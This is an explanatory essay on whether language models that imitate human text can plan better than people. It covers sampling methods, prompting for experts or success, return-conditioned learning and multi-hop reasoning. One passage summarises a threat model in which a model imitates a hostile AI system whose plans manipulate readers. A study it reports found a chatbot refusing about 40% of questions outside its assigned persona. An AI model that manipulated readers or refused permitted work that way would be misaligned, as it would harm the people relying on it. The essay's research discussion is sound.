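Averaging doesn't cancel errors that are in the same direction. If the three planners had said 7, 8 and 9 months, the average would be 8, and its squared error would be 25, only slightly below the planners' average squared error of 25.7. Planners' estimates of cost and time do tend to err in the same direction, toward optimism.

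However, a language model at low temperature writes the most common figure in the text it learned from, which may not be near the average. If half of the plans for a certain kind of project give six months because that is customary, the model will write six months too, even if the other half range from ten months to thirty. A user can instead draw many estimates at temperature 1 and average them. This works for costs and dates but not for the plan itself, because a compromise between two good plans can be worse than either. For example, averaging a route around the left of a fortress with one around the right gives a route straight into the fortress.

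Cunningham distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. For the lowest, a model's error must be no larger than the average person's. The second grade compares it with the error of everyone's averaged answer, the third with that of the best individual, and the highest with that of whoever gave the best answer to each question. He thinks a model that imitates people can easily reach the first three by removing noise and combining people's expertise. However, he found little evidence that models had surpassed people, partly because many benchmarks treat human answers as correct by definition.

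### From a move to a plan

Most written plans are for a situation that nobody has faced before in quite the same form, so there aren't many people's plans for that situation to average. The network has to estimate what various people would have written by extrapolating from plans for other situations. This kind of extrapolation evidently worked for the chess models in unfamiliar positions, but they were trained on an enormous number of games that all followed the same small set of rules.

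Even a perfect extrapolation would leave a problem that doesn't arise with single moves. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so the vote is on how to continue, not on the whole plan. Suppose 60 per cent of planners would begin with step A and then split evenly between three plans, while the other 40 per cent would begin with step B and all follow the same plan. A model at low temperature would begin with A and finish with a plan that only 20 per cent of planners support, even though the most popular plan, with 40 per cent, begins with B.

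Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that a low temperature favours the likeliest complete texts. To get that effect, one would have to raise the probability of each complete text to some power α and then sample from the result, which they call the power distribution. Low temperature instead applies the power at each step, after the probabilities of everything that could follow have already been added together. The relative weights for a first step s are

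$$w_{\text{low temp}}(s) = \Big(\sum_{y} p(s,y)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{whole text}}(s) = \sum_{y} p(s,y)^{\alpha}$$

where y runs over all the ways to continue and α is 1 divided by the temperature. Take α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. By the first formula, A gets 0.6⁴ = 0.130 and B gets 0.4⁴ = 0.026, so the model begins with A 84 per cent of the time. By the second, A gets 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.005 and B still gets 0.026, so it begins with B 84 per cent of the time.

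An example in *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might improve reasoning. A model asked for 2 + 2 guesses 60 per cent of the time and works the sum out the other 40 per cent. Its guesses are right 55 per cent of the time and its worked answers 95 per cent, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises accuracy only to about 74 per cent, because guessing is the more likely first step and the model now does it more often. Sampling by whole texts with α = 4 raises accuracy to 86 per cent, because working the sum out nearly always gives 4, which makes "work it out, get 4" the most likely complete text.

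### Sampling by the likelihood of the whole text

Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly for real text, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible document. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the powered probabilities of the two versions, with a correction for how easily the model proposes each. If the new version comes out ahead, it replaces the old one. If it comes out behind, it replaces it only some of the time, less often the further behind it is.
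4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block, and the process starts again.

The method requires no further training and no answer key. It does require about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Ji and colleagues reached the same target faster by having the model write several short continuations of each candidate token and favouring candidates whose continuations are likely. They also repeated the original tests and added a simpler method for comparison, in which the model answers 16 times and the most common final answer is chosen. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

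| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole-text sampling (Karan and Du) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Whole-text sampling (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Vote on 16 final answers | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

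Most of the gain over ordinary sampling comes from low temperature alone. Whole-text sampling adds 4 to 9 points, which brings a base model close to one that has been through reinforcement learning. In mathematics, though, the plain vote on final answers does better than either low temperature or whole-text sampling. Another small mathematical model did worse with whole-text sampling, solving at most 36 per cent of the science questions, compared with 43 per cent at low temperature.

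None of these tests involved a plan that somebody carried out. The closest test used 805 general requests, such as recommending something or answering an email, and had another AI model judge the answers. Whole-text sampling beat ordinary sampling for all three models that Karan and Du tried, while low temperature beat it for two and did worse for the third. This is slight evidence that whole-text sampling also helps where there is no single right answer, but the judge could only assess how good the answers seemed. The results show that base models can do better than ordinary sampling reveals, but they don't show that the models surpass the people whose text they learned from, because nobody compared the two.

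Another paper on the technique, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), credits it with a "global planning effect". Planning here means taking the likelihood of later text into account when choosing the next token. The method never estimates what would happen if somebody followed the plan.

In mathematics, likelihood is a decent substitute for quality because sound reasoning from different starting points converges on one answer while errors scatter. It is much less clear that good plans converge. In the earlier example, where planners split after step A, A might be "keep some cash in reserve", followed by three plans to enter different markets, each profitable. B might be "build the big factory now", which leaves only one way forward. Then 60 per cent of planners agree on a sound first step, but whole-text sampling rejects it because they divide among three good follow-ups, just as three similar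 candidates can divide their supporters and lose an election to a fourth whom most voters oppose. The probabilities would be identical if the planners who chose A disagreed afterwards because none of the three follow-ups was any good, and in that case favouring B would be correct.

A further problem is that a plan's probability is divided among all the ways of wording it, so a plan that people always describe in the same phrases has an advantage over an equally popular one that everyone describes differently. The method did not favour short texts in Karan and Du's experiments, even though every additional token lowers a text's total probability. Their mathematical answers averaged 679 tokens, against 600 from ordinary sampling. But the results suggest that favouring likelier texts helps only up to a point. Karan and Du got the best accuracy at a moderate α, and when Ji and colleagues had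 the model write 32 complete answers and kept the likeliest, it solved 68.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, no better than sampling at low temperature.

Differences in wording don't affect a vote on final answers, because "12" is the same vote however the model arrived at it. This kind of vote is hard to use for strategy, because two plans for entering the Brazilian market are never identical. Somebody has to decide which plans count as the same, and that decision may determine which plan wins.

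These methods also help less once a model has been through reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues found that, for one such model, low temperature cut the mathematics score from 49.2 to 41.2 per cent, while whole-text sampling raised it by only a percentage point. They suggest that the training had already concentrated the model's probabilities.

### What a vote can and cannot produce

Zhang and colleagues expect people worried about superintelligent AI to cite their chess result. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert's abilities or reason in new ways.

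In their formal setting, the model's choice for any single decision is one that at least one expert would sometimes make, because the winner of a vote must have had some votes. Changing the temperature therefore can't produce a move that no planner in the data would ever consider. The model also can't earn Cunningham's highest grade, because whoever gave the best answer to a question did at least as well as the vote.

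Over a long sequence of decisions, a vote among many players can produce a game that hardly any of them would have played alone. Suppose each player finds the right move 90 per cent of the time, independently at each turn. The chance that a given player makes 40 moves without an error is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If the players who err choose different wrong moves, the vote will almost always get all 40 right, using only moves that most players would find. Many human plans fail because of a forgotten detail or a lapse in execution, and this kind of consistency could help a great deal with those, without any new ideas. It doesn't help when a plan fails because everyone shared the same false belief about the market or the enemy.

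## Asking for expert plans or successful plans

When most planners share a false belief, a vote among them gives the wrong answer, and lowering the temperature doesn't correct it. But a few people may know the right answer, and the model learned from their writing too. A user can try to bring out that knowledge by conditioning, which means adding details to the prompt, such as a subject, an author's skill or a plan's result, so that the model predicts text that fits them.

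For a perfect imitator, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect. If the prompt establishes that a plan succeeded, the probability of plan a becomes

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = P(a)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid a)}{P(\text{success})}$$

where P(a) is how often people choose the plan and P(success | a) is how often it works. Take the hundred commanders from earlier, of whom seventy attacked and thirty withdrew, and suppose that 20 per cent of attacks succeed and 60 per cent of withdrawals. That makes 14 successful attacks and 18 successful withdrawals. A model that imitates only the successful commanders withdraws in 18 cases out of 32, or 56 per cent of the time, and its success rate rises from 32 to 42.5 per cent. Someone who always withdrew would succeed 60 per cent of the time. The model falls short of that because attacking is so popular that many of the successes were attacks.

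Describing a plan as successful in the prompt also doesn't ensure that the model will produce a plan that works. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that users can condition a model only on what it could observe, which for a language model means text. The model therefore predicts the kind of plan that people describe as successful, and people exaggerate how well plans worked.

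### Selecting by subject

In the earlier example of two authors who wrote mostly in their strong fields, the subject of each question selected the better author without any special request, and this lifted their imitator above both. Abreu and colleagues prove what such a result requires. With two experts, a and b, a model that samples at temperature 1 can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

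Here $r_x(a)$ is expert a's average score on question x, $g(a|x)$ is the share of the text about x that a wrote, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the test questions. On average, the better expert on a question has to write more of the text about it, and the questions where the experts differ most get the most weight in that average.

Suppose two strategists are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, their imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent. The quantity in the theorem is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in one field and (−0.4) × (−0.6) = 0.24 in the other, so its average is 0.24. If both strategists wrote equally in both fields, the average would be zero and the imitator would score 70 per cent.

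A positive value doesn't guarantee that the model beats both experts. Suppose one strategist is right 90 per cent of the time in both fields, the other is right 50 per cent of the time, and the better one writes 80 per cent of everything. The quantity is again 0.24, but the imitator scores 82 per cent and the better strategist 90. The proof adds two inequalities, one for beating each expert, and the model has to satisfy both. Here it satisfies only the one for the weaker strategist.

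A low temperature can add to the benefit. If each specialist always gives the same answer to the same question, a model at low temperature will give the answer of whichever specialist writes more about the field, and will score 90 per cent, the same as the two working as a team.

To test selection by subject, Abreu and colleagues again used their set of invented facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert a different accuracy in each cluster, so that an expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who knew nothing about a cluster never wrote about it at the strictest setting, but included a fact from it a fifth of the time at the loosest. With enough experts, GPT-2 completed nearly all the facts correctly, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of them. Its accuracy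 rose as the experts kept more strictly to their subjects.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But the procedure they describe corrupts each expert's beliefs separately, as in their voting experiment, so the wrong answers were probably scattered and voting may partly explain the result. Shared misconceptions are harder to overcome. Suppose one person in a hundred knows a fact and the other 99 believe the same falsehood. At low temperature, the model gives the true answer only if each of the 99 writes about the fact less than about a hundredth as often as the person who knows it. If one person in ten knows it, the threshold is a ninth.

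Selecting by subject is therefore more promising for tax law than for strategy. Few people without legal training write at length about depreciation schedules, but many people who have never run a company or commanded troops have published opinions on how to do it.

### A skill signal inside a chess model

Text can also reveal its author's skill without stating it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) investigated whether a model learns to detect that skill. He trained two small models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict 16 million Lichess games one character at a time, with no ratings in the text. He then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a piece of information from a network's internal activity. In the larger model, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above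 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Training on moves alone had evidently taught the model to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their next moves.

Karvonen also changed this estimate directly. He averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. He could add the difference to the model's activity to make it play like a stronger player, or subtract it to make it play like a weaker one. Each version played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of points won, with a draw counting as half a point.

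| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger model, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller model, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

When games began with 20 random moves, increasing the larger model's skill signal more than doubled its score. Karvonen argues that such games look like games between very weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. The probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The model could play much better than it did, and changing the skill signal closed part of that gap.

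In games from the normal starting position, the model had little hidden ability to recover. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the model's level, so the model was probably playing about as well as it could. The experiment therefore shows that a poor context can hide a model's ability and that a signal for skill can bring it out. It doesn't show that the signal can make a model better than the players it learned from, because these models were weaker than the average player in their training games.

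A muddled business plan may affect a language model as the random moves did, by making the author look unskilled.

### Telling a chatbot that it is an expert

Most users can't access a model's internals, but anyone can write "You are a world-class expert" at the top of a prompt. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended assigning such roles, known as personas. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on six commercial models, using 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

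No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on the science questions, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained significantly from an expert persona. The engineering expert raised its score by about 9 percentage points, but a later model in the same family did not benefit. The three personas with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese) often lowered scores, and all three made OpenAI's o4-mini less accurate on the science questions. However, the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by almost 10 points. When given a persona from the wrong field, the same model refused to answer in about 40% of attempts, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise.

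Apart from the oddities, this resembles Karvonen's result from a normal start, where subtracting skill made play much worse and adding it helped little. Commercial models have been through instruction tuning and usually reinforcement learning, which both push them towards correct answers whatever the prompt says about the author, so a persona may add little. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. A base model lacks this training, so its output should depend more on who the author appears to be, but this experiment did not include one.

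The questions were also multiple-choice, whereas planning involves deciding what to consider. A prompt that mentions an experienced logistics officer might lead a model to discuss fuel when it otherwise wouldn't. No published test seems to have measured whether personas improve plans that somebody then carries out. In another study, summarised by Search Engine Journal, personas improved tone and writing quality but reduced factual accuracy, and both effects were strongest in the models that were best at following instructions. A persona could therefore make a model's plans sound more expert while leaving them no better or making them worse.

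### Asking for a high score

Asking a language model for a successful plan seems better than asking for an expert's plan. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training method. It trains the same type of network as a language model on recordings from Atari games and other simulated tasks. At each step, the network receives the situation, the earlier actions and the return, which is the total reward the player went on to collect, and it predicts the player's next action. After training, a user enters a high return and the network produces the actions it associates with that return. On these tasks, the method matched or outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

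Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited data this method follows the Bayes' rule formula above, with "the return was g" in place of "the plan succeeded". *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several goals at once, so a user could ask for a given amount of reward and a given level of safety.

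The formula goes wrong when results depend on luck. Suppose half the people in the records took a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the other half took a sure payment of 3. Everyone who received 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 will gamble every time and earn 1 on average, a third of the sure payment. Asking for exactly 3 gives the sure payment, but the user has to know that 3 is the right amount. Asking for at least 3 is almost as good here, because the model then gambles one time in eleven and earns about 2.8 on average.

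No amount of extra data would change this, because the model correctly reproduces how people who received 10 had behaved. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one option always yields 1, and another yields 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When a user asks for 1, the model still chooses the second option a third of the time, and its average result is −0.17. Selecting the records with good results, much as books about famous entrepreneurs do, removes the failed gambles, so gambling always works in the records that remain.

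Paster and colleagues propose asking for a high average return instead. Their method sorts the recorded games into groups by how the player acted. A second network predicts what will happen next in the game, and the method penalises the sorting when knowing a game's group improves these predictions. This penalty prevents the method from separating lucky games from unlucky ones. The method then labels each game with its group's average return and trains the model on those labels. In the example with the sure 3, every gamble would be labelled 1, including those that returned 10, and a user could ask for the highest label.

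On three tasks involving chance, they compared this with the original method and with a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Asking for a high return | Estimating the value of actions | Asking for a high average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
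| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Something similar is possible with text when people have tried a plan many times. If a prompt establishes that a commander's approach succeeded in five out of five independent battles, the formula multiplies each approach's popularity by its success rate five times. The model then withdraws 99 per cent of the time instead of 56. A long record of success is much better evidence of skill than one success, and it also counteracts the popularity of a bad plan. Chess openings and franchise restaurants have such records, but a merger or an invasion happens once, so its label in the history books reflects only the result it happened to have.

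### Good results that are missing from the records

Even without luck, a model can only learn from good results that somebody achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a perfectly trained model can fall short of the return that a user asks for:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{p} + 2\right)H^2$$

H is the number of steps, each of which can earn at most 1. The chance that a step has an unexpected result is at most ε, and p is the share of the records that reach the requested return. The user also has to lower the request as rewards come in. Over ten steps, with ε at one in a thousand and p at 10 per cent, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If p is only 1 per cent, the formula gives 10.2, which is more than the whole possible reward and so guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and the shortfall will be smaller in many problems. But the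 guarantee is weakest for requests for rare results, which matter most for exceeding human performance.

With no surprises, the shortfall is zero if the records are unlimited and include the requested return. In practice, the number of records needed can be enormous. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a problem with two opening moves. The better one leads to a situation that the demonstrators usually handle badly, and the worse one leads to a situation that they handle better but that offers half the return. For most returns, the records make the worse opening look better. Only a very high return points to the better opening, and with 20 steps, fewer than one record in ten billion would contain it. The same problem would arise with an excellent new market that nearly every entrant has mismanaged.

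Asking for a successful plan can also fail when the records contain no successful plan to imitate. The two founders from earlier could each manage only one of the two steps their business needed, although their records together contain everything needed for success. Combining the good parts of different records is called stitching. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each step can do it, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning on the return can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls this the "central limitation" of conditioning on the return.

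### A planner wiser than anyone in the data

If nobody in the data achieved the result, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. A real network still produces an output, which depends on how the network generalises. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such generalisation could take a model past human performance. He imagined asking a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he thought there was a good chance that the network could extrapolate how one would behave.

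When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. To predict people's words well, a network has to learn what produces those words, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. It could then combine these characteristics in an imaginary person. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

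This idea has some merit. A model that has read plans by novices, competent managers and excellent ones might learn that better planners consider more of their rivals' possible responses, and then consider even more than the excellent planners did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a suitably simple structure could learn about high returns from records of low ones.

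But describing a wiser planner is easier than working out that planner's decisions. Very few chess fans can predict the world champion's next move, though any of them can predict that it will be strong. In games from a normal start, the signal for strong play was of little use to Karvonen's models, probably because they couldn't calculate well enough to act on it. When he made the signal too strong, the models wrote illegal moves and random characters. His intervention was cruder than a prompt, so the result doesn't refute Sutskever, but it does show that strengthening a model's representation of skill won't produce unlimited skill. Sutskever's argument is most plausible where the model already has the knowledge and reasoning that a wiser person would use, but the ordinary prompt fails to bring them out.

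Hubinger and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is who would write such a text. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, a heading that promised a full solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists, which is how most articles under that heading would begin. When they added the name of a research group to the heading, it wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of what someone making that claim would write.

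As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to control whose plan a model predicts. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional people, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. The same could become true of plans. Suppose a model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a person would write a plan as good as the prompt describes, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that an AI system would. If the prompt establishes that such a plan exists, an AI system is a hundred times more likely to have written it. Sutskever's prompt specifies a person, but a model might treat that as false or as the start of a story.

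Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model might predict the writing of an AI system with hostile aims, whose plan could be designed to manipulate the reader. Such a plan could do harm even if the model were less capable than the system it was imitating. They therefore expect careful conditioning to be safe, at best, up to the level of any conceivable person or group of people. That limit would be well above the best author in the data, and perhaps above any team that has existed. They claim that asking for more than people could produce is no longer asking for human writing, but they leave open whether a model could produce it.

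Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a model capable of superhuman work could still give users only human-level results. If the model predicts only what somebody might write today, and nobody alive could do a task at a superhuman level, then an accurate prediction will not be superhuman either. Asking for a text from 2050 might avoid this, but GPT-3.5 seemed to write such texts as if from its own time. When they asked an earlier version to judge newspaper articles, it often called an article inauthentic after they had changed the date to a later year. Those models are long obsolete, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the problem by labelling training documents with their real dates and web addresses.

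They advise asking for no more than the model can deliver. A user would write prompts that describe better and better authors or results, measure how good the outputs are, and stop when they no longer improve. In chess, measuring the outputs takes a few thousand games against a program of known strength. For a ten-year company strategy, the user could measure only how good each plan sounds, which may keep improving long after the plans have stopped getting better.

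## Joining knowledge that no single planner had

A prompt that asks for an expert's plan works best if somebody in the data had such a plan. But a plan can be new even if people have written about each of its parts. One trader's journal might describe how to get goods from the coast to a river town, and another's how to get them from that town across the mountains. A model that has learned both routes might propose the whole journey, even if nobody has written about it and neither trader could have proposed it.

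The pseudonymous writer Janus made a general claim of this kind in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about language models. In Janus's view, what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by what all the records together imply about how the world works, not by the "most capable trajectory", meaning the best performance recorded. Janus added that this knowledge may not be easy to extract. Proposition 1 of the transcendence paper doesn't contradict the claim, because its proof covers only situations that the experts responded to.

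### Questions that no expert could answer

Abreu and colleagues tested joining with the same invented facts they had used to test voting and selection by subject. About 54,500 facts linked some 25,000 people, places and other things. This time, each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The test used two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and the two facts came from different clusters. For example, a question might ask which award the screenwriter of a certain work had received. One expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew that person's awards, but no expert knew both.

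The model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-hop sentences, each of which combined two facts that the same expert knew. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34 per cent of the questions that no expert could answer. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20 per cent. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37 per cent, but doing the same for the two-hop sentences made no difference. When the model named the intermediate person before answering, it got over 60 per cent right.

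Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples. The paper offers an explanation based on simplicity. A model can memorise every two-hop answer separately, or it can store the single facts and a general rule for looking up one after the other. If training favours the simplest method that fits the data, it will favour the rule once

$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa_{\text{comp}}$$

where |D| is the number of different two-hop examples, $|F^{(1)}|$ is the number of single facts, and $\kappa_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of the rule, measured in stored facts. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so the rule should have been simpler unless it cost more than 25,500 facts. The model also had to store the single facts anyway, which makes the rule cheaper still. Yet it got most of the questions wrong. Either joining costs a real network much more than this count suggests,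 or training doesn't favour simplicity so strictly.

The argument does identify a practical difficulty. An expert can supply an example of joining two facts only if they know both. Someone who knows ten roads into a town and ten roads out can describe 100 routes through it, but ten people who each know one road in and one road out can describe only ten routes between them. Narrow specialists are ideal for selection by subject, but they supply few examples of joining.

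### What a written step changes

Naming the screenwriter helps because it splits the question into two that the experts have answered. One expert's paragraphs supply the name, and another's supply the award. Once the name is in the text, the model only needs to continue with that person's award. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection by subject. If both lookups were as reliable together as they are separately, the score would be close to 100 per cent, so something else must have gone wrong in many answers.

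If the network doesn't write down the intermediate name, it has to find and use that name in a single pass through its layers. According to the survey of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a network often finds the right name, but its higher layers fail to use it. Writing the name down makes it part of the input, so every layer can use it.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, investigated when such steps help. They give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Articles about countries name the capital and articles about cities describe the climate, but an article about France may say nothing about the weather in Paris. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use both kinds of article. For uncertain facts, the calculation is

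$$P(C|A) = \sum_B P(C|B)\,P(B|A)$$

where A is what the planner knows, C is what they want to find out, and B covers the possible intermediate states. Suppose some documents show that a port strike makes parts late 80 per cent of the time. Others show that a factory misses its launch date half the time when parts are late and 10 per cent of the time when they aren't. After a strike, the chance of a missed launch is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 per cent. A model that has never read about strikes and launches together would tend to ignore the strike and give the overall rate of missed launches. The formula does assume that the strike affects the launch only through the parts. If it also stops the finished product from leaving the country, the true risk is higher.

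Their experiment used artificial worlds of 100 variables that influenced one another. Each training example showed a small neighbourhood of related variables, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. A small transformer estimated probabilities for those pairs much better when it first wrote out intermediate variables. It did about as well choosing these variables itself as it did when the researchers supplied them, but writing out irrelevant variables didn't help. Another model saw nearly all the variables at once, including the missing pairs, and answered directly. It needed over three times as much training to match the accuracy of the model that learned from small neighbourhoods and wrote out intermediate variables.

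The benefit largely disappeared when the neighbourhoods didn't match the real influences, because the model then had no reliable single steps to join. Much writing about strategy may have this problem. For example, a biography might describe a founder's morning routine alongside the company's profits, though the two may have little to do with each other.

### Joining facts without writing

A model can't join facts through written steps alone, because something has to suggest the connection before the model can write about it. Researchers have therefore measured how well models join facts when they answer immediately, without writing out steps.

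It is easy to overestimate how well language models join separate facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. Their test therefore leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

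Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled this by inventing 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer and a friend. All the people appeared in texts that stated single facts, but only some also appeared in joined texts, which stated facts such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then trained the models on two-hop questions about some of the people in the joined texts and tested the models on questions about everyone else. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions that the smallest model answered correctly.

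| Joined texts in pretraining | New questions about people in the joined texts | Questions about people who were never in them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database entries | 76 | 1 |

In the first row, the model had learned 97 per cent of the single facts. It apparently learned to join facts about particular people, not facts in general. Models with up to six times as many parameters did no better without joined texts, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 per cent throughout. The second row suggests that ordinary prose may teach a model to join facts in writing without teaching it to do so silently, because a careful author names the intermediate step.

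Larger models have had similar trouble with unfamiliar facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to join two invented facts learned in later training, but could join an invented fact to a real one. *Physics of Language Models* put all the necessary facts in the prompt, in seven short sentences, so the models didn't have to remember anything. Even so, none of its 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The best reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when unrelated text surrounded the facts.

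Commercial models have since done much better on widely known facts. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, while Anthropic's Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. Earlier claims that language models can hardly do this are therefore out of date. But Gemini's accuracy fell by over two fifths with the extra hop, and if it fell by the same proportion with each further hop, Gemini would answer only about 6 per cent of six-hop questions correctly. These models have also had later training, so we can't tell from their scores how much imitation contributed.

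Training a model to imitate text may even make it worse at joining facts without writing out the steps. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that runs its layers twice and passes the intermediate name from the first run to the second. Two of its three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the researchers trained the network to predict every token, as in pretraining, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts. The corpus was artificial, so the effect may be weaker in real text.

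### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also combine thousands of weak hints into one fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five cities code names such as City 50337 and trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of each city's distance and direction from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, which required combining the location it had inferred with what it already knew.

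The model was much worse at joining two inferred facts. It could often state the formula of an unknown arithmetic function from examples of its inputs and outputs. But it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one such function to the result of another, even though it had practised this with other functions. GPT-4o similarly could join a new fact to an old one but not to another new one.

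The paper calls the ability unreliable, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. It could still be valuable to a planner. For example, delivery records from many firms might together imply that one supplier fails every winter, even if nobody has said so. Models may also learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that their other training data supported than from sources that data contradicted.

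### Joining routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied planning more directly by training transformers to find routes through networks of one-way connections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a valid route between them. To find new routes, a model needs to know which places are directly connected and which places lead to which destinations. Wang and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer could store this information. In training, however, the model doesn't learn that a place leads to a destination unless some example passed through that place on the way there.

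Suppose the examples include a route from A through X to B and another from B through Z to C. To get from A to C, the model has to start with X, but no example with destination C went through X. In the simplified transformer that Wang and colleagues analyse, every example with destination C lowers the weight of steps that no such example took, even if those steps could lead to C. In tests with 100 to 500 places and transformers of up to six layers, accuracy was usually much lower when a route required joining several segments.

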